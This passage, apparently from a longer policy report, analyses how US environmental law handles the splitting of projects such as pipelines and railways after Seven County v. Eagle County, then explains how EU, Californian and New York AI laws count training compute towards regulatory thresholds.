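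An agency's limited control over a project is also a better reason not to regulate the rest of it than not to study it. Judge McHugh's separate opinion in the Gulf Coast case cited a case about a gated community near Phoenix. The developer needed an individual permit to fill desert streambeds that crossed the site, and the Corps examined only the streambeds. The Ninth Circuit held that the Corps also had to consider the permit's effects on the surrounding land. European law similarly required Austria to count the Italian part of the power line from Italy to Austria, although Austria had no power over that part.

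The government could have studied the whole pipeline. The federal wildlife service did examine all 593 miles of Flanagan South for effects on two endangered species, a bat and a beetle, but the Corps then made the resulting protective conditions binding only at the crossings.

The court did find that the Corps's permission to harm these species at the crossings required a NEPA review. The Sierra Club gained nothing from this, because it had argued throughout for a review of the entire pipeline, and the judges refused to consider a narrower review on appeal. They also declined to decide whether an agency could have reviewed the whole line voluntarily.

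### A review written in advance

The government also replied that it had already done the review. When the Corps issued Nationwide Permit 12 in 2012, it prepared an environmental assessment of utility lines in general and found no significant impact. When TransCanada later asked for confirmation that the permit covered its 2,227 crossings, the Corps did not prepare another assessment. Bacharach agreed that it didn't have to, because the confirmation authorised nothing beyond what the permit already allowed.

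There is a good case for reviewing a permit programme as a whole. The Corps avoids writing thousands of nearly identical studies of small trenches, and it can see the combined effect of many unrelated projects, which an agency looking at one pipeline might miss. The Irish system lacked this combined view when landowners were clearing the Burren a few acres at a time.

But an agency's study can count only what the agency can foresee. The Sierra Club complained that the Corps had never considered a large oil pipeline like this one. Bacharach answered that it could hardly have done so, since TransCanada had not yet proposed the pipeline. That excuses the Corps, but it also means the general study was a poor substitute for a study of the pipeline itself.

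The Corps had also studied mainly the effects of filling streams and wetlands. McHugh thought this plainly unlawful, because NEPA covers effects on land and air as well as water. To address this, the Corps had left some effects for its local engineers or other agencies to consider later. But when the pipeline came along, the Corps maintained that its NEPA work was complete. The Flanagan South judges criticised the same narrow view in a footnote.

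McHugh nevertheless voted to uphold the approval, because nobody had objected to the postponement when the Corps invited comments on the permit and the Sierra Club could not raise it afterwards. The majority dismissed the arguments about oil spills and cumulative effects on dry land for the same reason. A group that wants to contest how such a permit treats an oil pipeline may therefore have to object before any company has proposed the pipeline.

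Four offices of the Army Corps of Engineers approved the Flanagan South pipeline's water crossings, and each considered the combined effects on water in its own region. The Sierra Club argued that someone should have added up the effects along the whole route. For damage to water, the regional method is arguably better. Three pipelines crossing one river can harm it more than one pipeline harms each of three distant rivers, and a separate total for each pipeline would not show that.

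The courts' reply mostly addresses the worry that many small losses of wetland will add up, provided the engineers look carefully, but not the concern about the pipeline itself. No agency wrote a NEPA review of all of Flanagan South, which could have considered the cleared forest and the lost wetland together. The State Department wrote an impact statement for the Gulf Coast Pipeline, but it covered an earlier version of the project that would have run north into Canada. A separate agency regulates pipeline safety and must approve oil spill plans, but Bacharach described that as something TransCanada had to settle before it moved any oil, by which time the route would be fixed.

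### The 2026 permits

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers reissued its nationwide permits on 8 January 2026. The 57 permits are in force from 15 March 2026 to 15 March 2031, and the Corps' announcement, *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits* (2026), reports no major changes from 2021. *US Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Package* (2026), a summary by the law firm Troutman, notes that the new set explicitly makes data centres eligible.

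Nationwide Permit 12 now covers only oil and gas pipelines, while electric cables and water pipes have permits of their own. McHugh suggested narrower permits in 2015 because they would be easier to assess properly. The Corps still judges cumulative effects by region, and its engineers choose the region, which can range from a single lake to a state. For permits that require advance notice, a developer can usually start work if the Corps has not replied within 45 days, with exceptions for matters such as endangered species.

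Five environmental groups challenged the pipeline permit in federal court in Washington on 22 July 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites the Corps's own estimate that companies will use the permit 3,700 times a year, or 18,500 times over its life, directly affecting about 1,500 acres of water. The groups object that the permit still does not limit how often one pipeline can use it or how much wetland the pipeline can affect in total.

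Both sides can use those figures. The average is about 0.08 acres per use, a sixth of the half-acre limit in the 2012 permit, which suggests that most crossings are minor. But a national average can't show whether the damage is concentrated in a few watersheds, and 1,500 acres is a forecast, so the permit stays in force after companies reach it.

The complaint also argues that the Corps should have consulted the wildlife agencies about the programme as a whole. In 2020, a federal court in Montana accepted that argument about the 2017 permit, calling programme-wide review "the only way to avoid piecemeal destruction of species and habitat". The Corps maintains that it can consult about individual projects when they might affect a protected species. The Gulf Coast case involved the same disagreement, except that here the Corps wants to rely on the later, project-level review and its opponents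 want the earlier, programme-wide one.

One of the complaint's examples is a planned gas pipeline of about 291 miles through Mississippi, Alabama and Georgia. As an interstate gas line, it needs a certificate from FERC, so its full length should be reviewed even if the Corps counts each crossing separately. Oil pipelines need no such certificate, so they are more likely to go without a full-length review.

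AL Rivers Alliance's *Complaint* (2026) opened a second case against the permit five days later. The Climate Litigation Database's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* records no ruling in the first case. The groups in that case had sued over the previous version of the permit in May 2021 and dropped the suit in April 2026 because the new permit had replaced the one they were challenging. If the new case takes as long, the 2026 permit will expire before the case ends.

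## The Uinta Basin railway and US review since 2025

The D.C. Circuit let the Flanagan South oil pipeline operate without a full study mainly because federal agencies controlled so little of its route. In May 2025 the Supreme Court took a similar argument further in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about a railway in Utah. It held that an agency reviewing one project need not study others that are separate from it, and that judges should normally accept the agency's decision about what to include. The White House was already withdrawing the 1978 rules on connected actions, which opponents of project splitting had relied on for decades.

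### A railway for waxy crude

Oil companies in the Uinta Basin, in north-eastern Utah, produce a waxy crude that they want to sell to distant refineries. A coalition of seven Utah counties and a railway company planned an 88-mile line to connect the basin to the national rail network. In May 2020 the coalition applied for the required approval from the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses new railways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025).

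The Board finished a full environmental impact statement in August 2021. The law professor Glicksman (2025) notes in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that it ran to more than 3,600 pages. The statement covered matters such as wildlife habitat, erosion from the embankments and pollution from the trains. The Board acknowledged that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not study either in detail. It approved the railway several months later.

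Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the approval. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled largely in their favour and cancelled the approval. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains the court's reasoning. The Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits, and nobody disputed that this one was meant to expand oil production. The Board could therefore prevent the extra drilling and refining by refusing the line, so it had to study them.

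The federal government had lost in the appeals court but urged the Supreme Court not to take the case. When the Court took it, the government supported the railway. On 29 May 2025 all eight participating justices voted to reverse the appeals court's decision.

Nobody had accused the Board of splitting a project. It had studied the whole railway, and the wells and refineries would belong to other companies. But the case resembles that of the Idaho logging road, since the main purpose of each route was to carry one product out of a remote area. A ruling about what the Board could leave out of its review was therefore bound to affect splitting cases too.

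### Deference, and separate projects

Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of the justices, and the opinion contains two holdings that work differently.

The first is about how judges review an agency's choices, such as how long a statement should be, how much detail it needs and how far to trace indirect effects. Kavanaugh regarded these as mostly questions of fact and policy, and told courts to accept the agency's answers within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Judges still decide for themselves what a statute means, but NEPA is short and leaves most of these choices to agencies. Kavanaugh added that a defective statement does not always require a court to cancel the project. Opponents who prove that an agency split a project might therefore win only a better study, whereas the court in the Idaho case stopped construction.

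The second holding is that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one under review, particularly if they are outside its authority and other parties would carry them out. This applies even if the agency can foresee the other project, or if that project would never happen without the first. The majority relied on Public Citizen, a 2004 case in which the Court held that an agency is not the legal cause of an effect it has no power to prevent. The Board regulates railways, not oil wells or refineries. The majority rejected the appeals court's reasoning that the Board could stop the drilling by refusing to approve the railway.

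Justice Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. A railway must carry whatever lawful freight its customers bring, so the Board could not have refused the line because of the oil. Under this reasoning, an agency would still have to study a foreseeable effect if it could lawfully change or reject the project because of that effect. This would have left the law on splitting mostly unchanged, because an agency that divides its own plans can usually change every part.

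The second holding lets an agency leave separate projects out of its review, and the first gives the agency most of the say over which projects are separate. Kranz and Perls explain that judges decide the extent of an agency's authority for themselves, because that is a legal question, but will defer to the agency on how far a project extends, because that is a factual one. They think this could blur the distinction between separate projects and unlawful segmentation. An agency accused of splitting a project can now reply that it merely decided where the project ends, and a judge has to ask whether that decision was reasonable instead of where the project should have ended.

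### Homes beside a ski resort

The Court left some limits on an agency's choice of boundaries. Kavanaugh accepted that an agency might have to discuss the effects of other projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place to the project at hand", such as homes built next door to a ski resort at the same time. He also acknowledged a "gray area" in which indirect effects are harder to classify, but told judges to keep deferring to agencies there.

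The Court did not explain how close in place and time two projects must be, or whether being interrelated means more than being neighbours. The example suggests that two projects can qualify even if one would be worth building without the other, since houses also sell in places without skiing. On that reading, the Court's standard is slightly broader than the independent utility test. But it was only an example, and it did not affect the outcome in Utah.

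A judge who took closeness and agency control together would probably treat the earlier cases like this:

| Projects | Close in time and place? | Does one agency control both? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uinta railway and Gulf Coast refineries | No | No | Separate |
| Uinta railway and new wells in the basin | Near, but later | No | Separate |
| Ski resort and the homes next door | Yes | Not necessarily | The agency may have to consider both |
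| Jersey Jack road and its timber sales | Yes | Yes | One review |
| Four upgrades to the 300 Line | Yes | Yes | One review, though the agency has more room to disagree |

The logging road is still the easiest case. The argument that nobody would have built it "but for" the timber is now weaker on its own. But the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, and was already preparing the sales, so it would struggle to argue that the two were separate in time, place or authority.

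### Withdrawing the 1978 rules

The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rules, which defined connected actions, bound every federal agency. The Council has since withdrawn all its NEPA rules, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains why. President Carter ordered the Council to write binding rules in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. NEPA itself gives the Council only an advisory role, so the Council concluded that it no longer had the power to keep the rules.

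An interim rule published on 25 February 2025 removed the regulations, effective 11 April. The Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response. Its final rule took effect on 8 January 2026.

This weakness had been known since at least 1989, when the Council's chairman told a Senate subcommittee that the rules rested solely on an executive order and were always open to challenge, and asked Congress to put them on a firmer basis. Congress wrote parts of the rules into NEPA in 2023 but did not give the Council power to make rules.

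The Council's argument was about authority, so it did not have to claim that the rule against breaking an action into small parts was bad. It told agencies they could keep following their existing procedures, which mostly matched its own, while revising them. Agencies could also cite the Council's old rules when defending decisions made under those rules, so the 1978 definitions may keep appearing in court for some years.

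In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to use its 2020 rules as a model and to avoid the term "cumulative". Those rules, from the first Trump administration, had dropped the requirement to assess cumulative effects, which the Biden administration restored in 2022. The change matters most for small projects with different owners, because a test for connected actions would not cover them.

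### What the agencies wrote instead

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that seven departments and agencies published new procedures on 3 July 2025. Several replaced most or all of their binding rules with non-binding guidance. The approaches of three federal bodies show how much the protection against splitting now depends on who does the review.

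The Department of Agriculture (USDA) kept a binding but narrow rule. It abolished the separate NEPA rules of seven of its agencies, including the Forest Service. The explanation published with the final rule, USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), states that the department built the holdings of Seven County into the text. Under the rule itself, USDA's *National Environment Policy Act* (2026), officials deciding whether NEPA applies must consider "only the proposed action or project at hand". When they judge whether effects are significant, they consider short-term and long-term effects, harms and benefits, public health, the economy and quality of life. This list has no equivalent of the factor in the 1978 rules that stopped an agency from avoiding a finding of significance by dividing an action.

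USDA's rule also affects Friends of the Inyo, the 2024 ruling that stopped the Forest Service from covering one drilling project with two categorical exclusions. The rule covers cases where "one or more categorical exclusions applies to a proposed action". This seems to allow the combination that the court forbade, although another paragraph of the rule still refers to "a categorical exclusion that covers the proposed action". The official must check the action for unusual circumstances that would require a fuller study, but has sole discretion over which resources to check.

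One provision does help against splitting a project over time. While a review is under way, USDA may not take any step that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives. For example, it could not build half a road while reviewing the whole road. But the provision covers only the proposal under review, so it doesn't help if the agency has defined the proposal as only half the road.

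Highway officials had a much clearer rule. In June 2025, the Federal Highway Administration's own regulation contained the independent utility test and the related conditions on end points and later alternatives, so the Council's withdrawal did not remove them. The agency revised its NEPA regulations the following month, while the Navy, for example, rescinded its procedures.

The Department of the Interior took a middle course. Its final rule rescinded part of its regulations (Department of the Interior, 2026), and many of its procedures are now in a departmental handbook. An opponent of a mine who thinks Interior has divided it into phases can still cite the handbook, but a judge is less likely to enforce guidance than a regulation.

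Interior has also weakened one of the main reasons to split a project, which is to avoid a long review. For energy projects that qualify under an emergency declaration, it aims to finish a full impact statement in 28 days, while NEPA normally allows two years. Few developers would divide a mine to avoid a 28-day review, but a study written that quickly may not reveal much about the whole mine.

The department relied on the Supreme Court's ruling within a week. In its 5 June 2025 statement on the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana, it said it did not have to study the effects of burning the coal, because it had no control over the burning and the effects were too remote. It had done some of that analysis before the ruling and left it in the document as extra information.

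Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected that USDA's interim rule had dropped all mention of indirect and cumulative effects without explaining why. It argued that Seven County does not justify the omission, because the Court was concerned with new projects that the railway might cause, whereas cumulative assessment covers how much worse the railway's own effects become when added to existing pressures. If a line disturbs a protected bird, for example, the harm depends on how much of the bird's habitat other projects have already taken. This is a good distinction. It would let an agency focus on the project at hand while still taking account of earlier ones, such as dozens of earlier clearings in the Burren.

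### The first year of rulings

O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, reviewed the first year of rulings after the decision and found that courts repeatedly deferred to agencies and declined to require studies of separate projects. Their review describes selected rulings and does not give a success rate. No NEPA challenger has ever won at the Supreme Court.

The ruling most relevant to splitting is Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2025. When FERC reviewed a pipeline expansion, it left out its earlier approval to replace compressors, which push gas along the pipe. The court held that FERC had drawn a "manageable line" by treating the replacements as a separate project.

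FERC had lost on a similar question in 2014, when the D.C. Circuit examined for itself the links between the four upgrades to the 300 Line. Compressors and the pipeline they serve are physically linked at least as closely as those upgrades were. But a worn-out compressor needs replacing whether or not the line expands, so the case for independent utility was stronger for the replacements than for the upgrades. FERC had also approved the replacements before it reviewed the expansion, while two of the 300 Line projects were awaiting approval at the same time as the one in dispute. The Fifth Circuit's result may well be right under the older tests too.

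The method is more worrying than the result. Suppose a company has approval for routine replacement of its old compressors, installs machines far more powerful than the pipeline needs, and applies to expand the pipeline two years later. Most of the new equipment would already be in place, so the review of the expansion might cover little more than the remaining work. A judge who examined the links between the two steps would want to know why the company had bought such large machines, but one who asked only whether the agency had set a manageable boundary for its review might never reach that question.

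The Ninth Circuit, which decided the Idaho and California cases, used similar reasoning in Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. U.S. Forest Service in 2026. It held that the Forest Service did not have to study a separate housing development when it reviewed a mine. The Supreme Court, however, gave housing as an example of something an agency might have to consider, so the outcome in such cases will depend on how closely the projects are connected and how the agency describes the connection.

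The Utah case was about a full impact statement, but the Ninth Circuit has held that the same deferential approach applies to shorter environmental assessments. The Eighth Circuit gave deference "even greater force" for these assessments because they are supposed to be concise. This is understandable for a small project, but an agency that splits a large one usually does so to get a short assessment for each piece, and judges would then look least closely at those assessments.

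All these results come from a transitional period. Agencies take time to complete reviews under their new procedures, and opponents can sue only after a review is complete, so few cases reflecting both the ruling and the withdrawn rules have reached the courts.

### Which precedents still stand

Older rulings against splitting have lost different amounts of legal support, depending on whether judges based them on NEPA itself, the Council's rules or an agency's own regulation.

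| Ruling or test | Main legal basis | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Kleppe (1976): consider pending proposals together if their effects combine in one region | NEPA, as the Supreme Court read it | Still binding, with wide agency discretion |
| Thomas v. Peterson (1985): a road and the logging it serves | The 1978 definitions, with support from Kleppe | Definitions withdrawn, but the reasoning is still useful where one agency controls both parts |
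| Delaware Riverkeeper (2014): the 300 Line | The 1978 rules on connected actions and cumulative effects | Rules withdrawn, and courts now defer more to FERC |
| Friends of the Inyo (2024): no combining of exclusions | The wording of the old Forest Service rule | Probably weakened by the new wording |
| Independent utility for highways | Court rulings from the 1970s and highway regulations | Less affected by the Council's withdrawal |

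Kleppe is the safest of these, because neither the Council nor an agency can repeal a Supreme Court ruling. It is also the least demanding, since an agency can avoid it by delaying one of its proposals.

Earthjustice lists further rulings on cumulative effects that predate the 1978 rules and so cannot depend on them. In 1972 the Second Circuit reasoned that even a slight increase in pollution can do significant harm in a place that is already polluted. In 1975 it said Congress passed NEPA partly to deal with the combined effects of small, unrelated decisions. The Fifth Circuit did not rely on the statute alone in a ruling that same year, which also cited guidelines the Council had issued before its binding rules. But in 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that an impact statement must disclose cumulative consequences. An agency that ignores them completely would be taking a risk, even if its new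 procedures no longer mention them.

Seven County has clearly ended one line of cases. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit required FERC to consider emissions from the power plants that a gas pipeline would supply, but in 2025 it acknowledged that Seven County had overtaken that ruling. The 2017 ruling concerned the effects of other companies' plants, though, not the division of a single project.

### Restoring the text or inviting division

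Supporters see the ruling as a return to what Congress wrote. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that lower courts had enforced NEPA's procedures so aggressively that a law about paperwork stopped many federal projects. The Utah case supports this to some extent. The Board had written 3,600 pages, and the appeals court wanted more about industries that the Board did not regulate. NEPA requires agencies to review the effects of "the proposed agency action", and a railway agency has no special knowledge of refineries. *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, finds little new in the decision but considers it a useful confirmation of earlier limits.

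Glicksman expects that agencies will "almost certainly" take advantage of the ruling by trying to turn one project into several. Agencies have a history of dividing proposals so that no piece seems significant enough to need a full environmental impact statement, and courts used to look beyond the agency's own description of a project. Glicksman also objects that the majority gave no empirical support for its account of the delays and costs that NEPA causes, and did not mention the damage that reviews had prevented.

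Kranz and Perls instead criticise the Court's assumption that other federal, state, local and tribal authorities would review the drilling and refining when companies applied for permission. That reasoning is fair if each authority does so, but agencies and Congress are exempting more projects from review. The parts of a project that one agency leaves out may then go unstudied, as most of Flanagan South did.

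Both sides have a point, but about different holdings. The limit on separate projects is reasonable for oil wells that the Board neither planned nor regulated. It doesn't justify dividing a single project, because it applies only after somebody has decided that the projects are separate. Judges could make that decision carefully and still follow the ruling. The deference makes this less likely, because judges are told to respect the boundary the agency draws, and the agency gains from drawing it narrowly.

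Congress could settle the matter by defining connected actions in NEPA itself, where no president could remove the definition by revoking an order. The Congressional Research Service lists writing the Council's old rules on scope into the statute as one option. Some of the bills it describes would instead have narrowed reviews, including two amendments in the previous Congress that would have confined them to effects that an agency can regulate directly. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have let developers pay for a review that no court could examine, even if the project had been improperly divided. A Senate committee then proposed a version without the protection from lawsuits.

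## What AI laws count towards a training-compute threshold

American environmental review mostly depends on whether an agency considers a project's effects significant. AI laws instead use fixed thresholds, most often for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26.

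Developers usually train a model in stages, each of which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. The developer then continues from the same weights, and may fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A threshold in FLOP therefore needs a rule about which stages to add up, just as a threshold in kilometres needs a rule about which sections of road to add up.

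### Why legislators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) sets out the advantages of using training compute as a measure. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's view. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects rich companies. A regulator could partly check the figure from records of hardware use, without seeing the model's design.

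Compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capability, and it is becoming less reliable because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. The number of hectares affected is a similarly rough proxy for damage to a bog.

### What happens above 10^25

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act classes such models as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) then has extra duties to test the model, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover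 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, but it has to meet the duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This makes the system more like England's, with its safety net for small projects, than like Ireland's old 50-hectare rule for peat.

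A lower figure helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. That status brings lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft figure as 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 FLOP in the final version.

The 10^25 threshold did not change in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act that July, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) includes nothing on how to count compute. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they expected the current one to catch too many older models. The number it would catch was uncertain, since their projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models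 to about 2,000.

### What goes into the total

Recital 111 of the Act explains that the "cumulative" total includes compute for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data is training material that a model produced.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

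| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Changing the model's weights, at any stage | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer threw away | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
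| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, failed data experiments and exploratory research | No |

Counting the generation of data can greatly increase the compute total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 540 times as many operations to produce each move as to train on it, so a rule that counted only changes to the weights would have missed more than 99% of the operations. Reinforcement learning for language models also depends on the model generating many attempts.

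The exclusion for parent models, by contrast, lowers a model's total. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses 10^24 FLOP to generate answers from that model and 3 × 10^24 to train a smaller one on them, a technique known as distillation. The smaller model's total is only 4 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger one. A practical argument for the exclusion is that without it, every small model distilled from a large one would cross the threshold.

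On some points the Commission was stricter than the experts. The experts would have left out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledged that recital 111 lists it. They agreed that a developer who merges several models into one should add up the compute behind them. But when a developer builds a "mixture of experts", a model that activates only some of its parts at a time, from existing models, they would have counted only the compute behind the largest part. If ten models each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the combined model would start at 5 × 10^24 under the experts' method and 5 × 10^25 under the Commission's, before any further training. The Commission's choice seems safer, because the experts noted that their own approach could let a developer hide compute.

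### Later stages by the same company

A company can't avoid the European threshold simply by training its own model in stages. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins when the large pre-training run starts. Any later work on the model by the provider, or on its behalf, is treated as development of the same model, even after release.

For example, a company might pre-train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and release it, then add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later and another 2 × 10^24 the year after that. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the last stage takes the model over the threshold. Unlike Austria's formula for extensions, the guidelines have no five-year look-back period and no minimum share below which a later stage is left out of the total.

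One weakness is that recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", so a company could argue that training after release doesn't count. Under the guidelines it does count, since providers are supposed to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. That reading is more sensible because developers often keep training a model after releasing it, but the Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

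The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had first proposed a compute test that the final text drops. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), published in April, would have presumed that a company's own modification created a distinct model under the systemic-risk duties if the modification used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

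The timing of the notice also makes it harder to train a model first and notify the Commission later. Developers have usually reserved the computers they need before pre-training begins, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total compute by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training will take months. If the estimate is lower, the developer must monitor actual and expected compute, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has crossed the threshold or will cross it. The notice must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it.

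### Modifying another company's model

Many companies further train models that others have published. The Commission did not want all of them to take on a provider's duties, so it treats a company that modifies another's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

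If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier can therefore use up to 10^25 before it becomes a provider. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original figure has to use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, if the model has systemic risk. In this example, that limit is three times stricter. For other models, the fallback is a third of 10^23.

The limit is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. When the guidelines came out, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit. If a modification does reach it and the original model already posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

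It is not always clear who made a modification, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service without holding the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment and suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Several modifications in a row

The guidelines contain no rule for adding successive modifications by outside companies. The table shows how this affects an original model that took 9 units of compute, just below the European threshold of 10, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. An outside company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than 3 units.

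| Further training | Total | Who must notify the Commission, on the figures alone |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer adds 2 | 11 | The original developer |
| Another company adds 2 | 11 | Nobody |
| Another company adds 4 | 13 | Probably that company |
| Three other companies add 2 each, one after another | 15 | Nobody |
| One other company adds 2 on three occasions | 15 | Unclear |

The company that adds 4 units becomes a provider because its added compute equals 44% of the original model's. It must then calculate the model's total compute, which should include the compute used to produce the weights it started from. The guidelines do not discuss this case directly, but they require developers who build on existing weights to count that compute.

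The company that adds 2 units has nothing to notify, because it isn't a provider, even though its model is above 10^25. The April draft would have covered it by requiring an outside company to add its own compute to the original model's if it knew the original figure or could reasonably have known it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* describes the same proposal. The AI Office reasoned that the first company would not have assessed its model for systemic risk, since the model was below the threshold, so nobody would unless the second company did. That was a good reason for the rule, and the final guidelines do not explain why it was removed.

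For a single modification, this gap affects only original models trained with between 7.5 and 10 units of compute, because adding a third to anything smaller doesn't reach the threshold. If several companies modify the model in turn, the original can be much smaller.

The last row is unclear because the guidelines compare "the modification", in the singular, with the original model. The Commission could reasonably treat three rounds of training by one company as a single modification, which would total 6 units and make the company a provider. But the guidelines do not require this, and they set no look-back period that would establish how far apart rounds must be to count separately.

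The Commission can still act when three separate companies are involved. The one-third test is only indicative, so officials can ask whether a modification has significantly changed the model, and they can designate a model that has become powerful enough. Both powers depend on the Commission knowing about the model, which nobody has to report in these cases.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and later adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold. As in Europe, the time between stages makes no difference.

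A developer above the threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If it and its affiliates together also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The Californian definition is clearer than Europe's about later stages but less complete otherwise. It doesn't mention synthetic data or define a "material" modification, which leaves some room to ignore small modifications.

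It is also awkward to apply when a model passes between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds the same again. The definition of a frontier model seems to add the two amounts, so the model would qualify. But a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or means to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. If only its own compute counts, neither company has any duties. A court might instead count the original run towards the second company's total, since the definition of the model includes that run.

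New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a test based partly on a developer's compute spending. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and uses annual revenue of more than $500 million to identify large developers. Since it largely follows California's definitions, it should count a developer's later training stages similarly.

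President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It called for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold did not say whether fine-tuning counted, although another part of the order mentioned fine-tuning. A developer that stopped pre-training just below 10^26 could have argued that later reinforcement learning did not count, and the government could have replied that this was training too. President Trump withdrew the order on 20 January 2025, the same day he withdrew the order behind the old NEPA rules, so the question now matters only as a warning to people who draft thresholds.

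### Measuring a training run

Checking a project against a threshold in hectares requires a land survey. To measure training compute, a developer may use either of the two methods described in the Commission's guidelines, or another method that is accurate enough.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers: the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's maximum operations per second, and the share of that maximum achieved during training. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of the maximum, a cluster of that size would reach Europe's threshold in about 18 days and California's in about six months.

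The other method uses the model's design. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. The guidelines give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

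6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones.

The hardware method covers everything that runs on the developer's own chips, but it can't easily separate work that counts from work that doesn't. The design method can separate the stages, but to use it the regulator needs details that companies prefer to keep secret. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

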